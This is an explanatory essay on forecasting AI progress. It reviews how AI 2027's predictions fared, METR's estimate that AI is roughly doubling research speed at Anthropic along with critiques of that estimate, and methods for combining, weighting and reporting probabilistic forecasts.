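AI 2027 is easier to check than most scenarios because it contains many numerical predictions for specific dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that quantitative progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario.

To get this figure, Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each quantity a pace multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation, which was $300 billion when AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, is a rough example. The scenario has valuations of $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI's took six months to reach that level, around October. Its pace was therefore two divided by six, or about 0.33. Lifland and Kokotajlo then combined the multipliers by category, and their aggregates ranged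 from 58 to 66 per cent.

The scenario overestimated AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. It forecast 85 per cent by mid-2025, and the best system scored 74.5 per cent. It underestimated revenue, putting OpenBrain's at an annualised $18 billion, while OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo also think that no company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they are very unsure because companies keep the size of their training runs secret.

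In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those intervals by the pace multiplier gives the following dates.

| Pace relative to AI 2027 | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the dates based on a 65 per cent pace to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Later data raised the estimated pace. In July 2026 they added a note giving a preliminary estimate of about 75 per cent, and in August Lifland and colleagues estimated 70 to 90 per cent.

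They were grading their own work, and some of their choices changed the result. When they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the mean pace was 75 per cent and the median 84. At 84 per cent, AI would automate coding in May 2027, seven months earlier than at 65 per cent. They think the average by category is the better indicator. That is reasonable, because otherwise a subject with many predictions would count many times. But they could have announced the rule when they published the scenario.

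The forecast's grade on METR's 80 per cent time horizon depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the mistaken graph the group had shared. AI's contribution to software research was also behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

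Grading qualitative predictions takes even more judgement. The scenario predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not see an especially large amount of this, but they judged the spirit of the prediction correct because people were using agents more autonomously. A stricter grader could have marked the prediction wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo published their quantitative predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so anyone can regrade those under other rules.

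### METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026, new evidence suggested that one part of the scenario was ahead of schedule. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

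METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear specifications. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

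METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80 per cent, and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used these figures to estimate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which makes 1.72. The table applies this arithmetic to METR's other results, and to the possibility that AI accounts for only half of the acceleration.

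| Overall speed compared with the past | AI responsible for 80% of the increase | AI responsible for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 (main analysis) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.8 (top of the confidence interval) | 2.44 | 1.90 |

Outsiders can't check which row or column is right. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80 per cent is therefore a judgement by experts who saw evidence that the public can't see.

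Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what the finding would require. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. If AI doubles the overall pace without adding training compute, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast, and she allows for a range of two to three times. Suppose that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Then

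*s* = √(*l* × *c*),

where *s* is the speed of algorithmic progress, *l* is how much AI multiplies researchers' labour, and *c* is the computing power for experiments, each compared with its previous trend. If *c* is 1 and *s* is between 2 and 3, *l* must be between 4 and 9. Cotra raises this to roughly 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12.

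In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. In the formula, doubling *c* halves the labour uplift needed, to between 2 and 4.5. Tadepalli therefore expects that experiment compute contributed about as much to the acceleration as AI did.

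Tadepalli also doubts the staff's estimates. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than give up its best models. Researchers at OpenAI said they would give up 40 per cent of their team to keep frontier AI instead of using GPT-5.2, which Tadepalli converts into an uplift of about 1.3. That figure probably understates AI's total effect because it leaves out any contribution from GPT-5.2, and Tadepalli thinks the true uplift is somewhat higher. His point about experiments is stronger, and Anthropic could settle much of it by publishing how its experiment compute has grown.

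### A result the forecasters' own model had nearly ruled out

Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold acceleration of research due to AI would be five months ahead of AI 2027. Overall progress could still be at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, because the scenario can be too slow about one quantity and too fast about others. But AI's effect on research drives the rest of the scenario, so being ahead there matters more than being ahead on revenue.

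Their August model had not expected it. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the group's, it gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration that large by November. Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

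Lifland and colleagues now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance of it arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

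| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of AI's help exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

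The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on METR's report or on data from Anthropic, and all of them would be less accurate if the acceleration turned out to be smaller or to have another cause.

The last method keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate and discards the rest, which is more than 96 per cent of runs with Kokotajlo's parameters. The remaining runs are a good guide if the equations are right and only the parameters were wrong. But if the equations leave out something important, such as faster growth in experiment compute, those runs match the data for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of their model's error and reached no strong conclusion. Until they find it, readers have little reason to prefer the date this method gives to those from the simpler extrapolations.

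Tadepalli also points out that METR measured progress in AI research, but many people who forecast later dates doubt a different step. They think AI that can automate AI research might still lack the data to master other kinds of work. METR's report contains no evidence about that step, so it should affect the forecast for automated research more than the forecast for superintelligence.

### Forecasters who expected too little

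Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on four AI benchmarks. They expected the best system to score about 13 per cent on competition mathematics (MATH) by June 2022, but it scored 50 per cent. On general knowledge (MMLU), they expected 57 per cent and the result was about 68 per cent. AI did worse than they predicted only on a test of resistance to deliberately altered images. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in June 2022, produced similar underestimates.

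The writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts, including his own, against what happened over roughly the next 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he joined the LEAP panel later that year.

| Quantity | Other forecasters | Todd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
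| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming), end of 2026 | Below Todd on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours for most | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by December 2027.

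Company leaders were the only group who were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. According to Todd, someone who assumed that anything these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. He also rates AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, although it also predicted some things too early and others too late. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

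Forecasts of slow change have done badly on AI's abilities but well so far on the economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is the usual outside-view approach, since unusual runs tend to end, but this one continued. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a benchmark. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to go from 2 to 4 per cent as from 10 to 20. Someone who expects another two-point rise, from 10 to 12 per cent, will make a forecast that is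 far too low.

### One history, several explanations

Between 2021 and 2026, cautious forecasts of AI's abilities were usually too slow, and so were many forecasts based on older, slower trends. That is a good reason to distrust a date that a forecaster moved later just to seem moderate.

The record is weaker evidence than the number of missed forecasts suggests, because the misses weren't independent. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up on several measures around the time developers released the first reasoning models, in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster who didn't foresee them would have underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and time horizons at once. Epoch AI adds that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

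No one has scored the reference-class models of AGI either. Davidson's central estimate was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, which can't be tested until AGI arrives or 2036 passes. Even then, one outcome would be weak evidence of whether 8 per cent was a sensible figure in 2021. The record also includes older predictions of human-level AI, many of which failed because they were too early.

A model can also come close to the truth for the wrong reasons. In the first AI 2027 timelines forecast, a bug fix and other corrections moved the time-horizon median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher, which is a more advanced system, in 2027. If they are right, the faulty version will have come closer than the corrected one, and a reader who chose between them by outcome would pick the version with the bug.

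Several equations also fit the recent data. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on LessWrong, tries other trend lines on METR's graph of the Anthropic index. One of them has a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and dprkay thinks it matches the data quite well. If AI were responsible for 80 per cent of that smaller increase, it would be speeding up progress 1.5-fold instead of 1.7-fold. The two curves also imply different futures, because a steeper trend might last, whereas a company can't count on another jump every year. Results from the next few models would help to distinguish between the curves.

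### Combining two forecasts

Because the record doesn't single out one model, a forecaster may want to use several. Suppose an ad-hoc model gives a milestone a 50 per cent chance by some date and a reference class gives it 5 per cent. The simplest combination is a weighted average of the probabilities,

*p* = *w* × *p*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *p*₂,

where *w* is the weight on the ad-hoc model. With equal weights, this gives 27.5 per cent.

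The other common method averages the logarithms of the odds:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w* × ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) + (1 − *w*) × ln(*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)).

A 50 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 1, and a 5 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 19. With equal weights, the combined odds are 1 to √19, or about 1 to 4.4, which is a chance of about 19 per cent.

| Weight on the ad-hoc model | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
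|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 9% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 19% |
| 80% | 41% | 36% |

Averaging probabilities makes sense when one of the two models is probably about right but nobody knows which. If each has an even chance of being the one to trust, the rules of probability give 27.5 per cent. Averaging log odds makes more sense when both forecasts are noisy estimates based on similar evidence. It gives more influence to forecasts near 0 or 100 per cent, which helps if such confidence is justified but does harm if it isn't. If the reference class had given 0.1 per cent instead of 5, averaging the probabilities would give 25 per cent and averaging the log odds only 3.

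An ad-hoc model and a reference class use very different evidence, and either could be badly wrong, so averaging their probabilities is usually safer. A forecaster can publish both results to show how much the method matters.

Before combining two forecasts, the forecaster has to check that both give the chance of the same event by the same date. If the ad-hoc 50 per cent is for a superhuman coder and the 5 per cent is for AGI, averaging them is meaningless. Suppose AGI can't come before a superhuman coder, and has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by that date if the coder does. The ad-hoc model then gives AGI a 30 per cent chance. Weighting the 30 and 5 per cent equally gives 17.5 per cent if the forecaster averages probabilities and 13 per cent if they average log odds. The 60 per cent is another guess, about the step from superhuman coder to AGI, which Tadepalli doubts.

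### What justifies unequal weights

A record of scored forecasts is the best reason to give models unequal weights. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and one gave a 40 per cent chance to a result that happened while the other gave it 10 per cent. The odds in favour of the better model become 4 to 1, so its weight rises to 80 per cent. Five such results would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1 if they were independent. But if all five had the same cause, such as the development of reasoning models, the odds should stay much closer to 4 to 1. The record also has to be relevant to the question being forecast. In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on next year's benchmarks was almost unrelated to beliefs about existential risk, so such accuracy may not justify much extra weight on a forecast for 2050.

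The weight given to a reference class should also depend on its quality. A class of 172 roads deserves a lot of weight in a forecast of a road's cost, but a class that has two members or contains only successes deserves much less, however neutral it sounds. An ad-hoc model should get less weight if an audit finds that its predicted date depends on a parameter nobody has measured, or if a small, defensible change in the curve moves that date by years. It shouldn't get more weight for being detailed, since each added detail could be wrong.

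Updating a reference-class forecast is sometimes better than averaging it with an ad-hoc one. A reference class such as Davidson's leaves out recent evidence about AI by design, so a forecaster can start from its 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19, and then add that evidence. If METR's finding is five times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by the date as in one where it doesn't, the odds become 5 to 19, or 21 per cent. If it is ten times as likely, they become 10 to 19, or 34 per cent. The forecaster still has to judge how strong the evidence is, but anyone who disagrees can replace that one number. The forecaster shouldn't then average the result with an ad-hoc model based on the same finding, because that would count the finding twice.

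As with any other parameter, the forecaster should choose the weights before seeing the combined date. According to Lifland and colleagues, each member of the AI Futures Project set their own weights for the group's three methods in August, and the group published the members' forecasts separately. Brendan Halstead's median for an Automated Coder was January 2029, about midway between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. A single group median would have been close to his and would have hidden a disagreement of more than two years.

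### Reporting the result

A forecast should give at least the most likely year and the median year, because readers tend to mistake one for the other. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 10 per cent in 2030, with smaller chances in every later year. The most likely year is 2027, although the milestone has an 80 per cent chance of not arriving then. The chances add up to 47 per cent by the end of 2029 and 57 per cent by the end of 2030, so the median is in 2030.

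AI 2027 had this problem from the start. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about the difference between their most likely year and their median on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, "to prevent misunderstandings". By then many readers already knew the scenario by its title. A scenario set in its most likely year should give the median on the same page and in the same size of type.

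A range shows how lopsided a forecast is, which a headline giving only the median hides. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the 10th percentile for an Automated Coder at January 2027, the median at November 2027 and the 90th percentile at April 2030. The 10th percentile is 10 months before the median, and the 90th is 29 months after it.

The report should also say what the forecast assumes, as the AI Futures Project did in August. If someone gives a milestone a 60 per cent chance in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown, and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 45 per cent. A company planning its hiring needs the overall figure, but a government deciding whether to impose the slowdown also needs the 60 per cent, which is the chance if there is no slowdown. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around such conditional questions,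 since a probability that doesn't depend on what decision-makers do gives them little help.

Forecasters should label each important input to show whether they measured it, borrowed it or judged it. For a borrowed input, they should also note how the source obtained it. For a forecast based on METR's report, the labels might look like this.

| Input | Label | How the source obtained it | What would change it |
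|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index growing 1.9 times as fast as before | Borrowed | METR's measurement from Anthropic's data | Scores of the next few models |
| AI responsible for 80% of the acceleration | Borrowed | METR's judgement, partly from redacted evidence | Data on experiment compute |
| Researchers' uplift of 12 | Borrowed | Informal polls of Anthropic's staff | A controlled study |
| Acceleration continues through 2027 | Judged | – | A slower or faster index over six months |

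The last column is more useful if the forecaster says in advance how far each result would move the forecast. When Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates in April 2026, they gave four reasons, but only after the evidence had come in. A forecaster who gives some milestone a 30 per cent chance could instead write that this will rise to 40 per cent if the index keeps up its pace until June 2027, and fall to 20 per cent if it doesn't.

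These figures also have to be consistent with today's forecast of 30. If the two results are equally likely, 40 and 20 must average 30, as they do. A forecaster who can only think of results that would raise the number should raise it now, or look harder for results that would lower it. Tadepalli thinks people's reactions to METR's report were suspiciously asymmetric, and a list written beforehand would let others check for such asymmetry.

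Finally, the forecaster should decide which predictions count, how to combine them, and who will grade them, and publish these grading rules with the forecast. For a scenario like AI 2027, that would mean deciding at the start whether to average by category or by prediction, and asking someone outside the team to fill in the spreadsheet.
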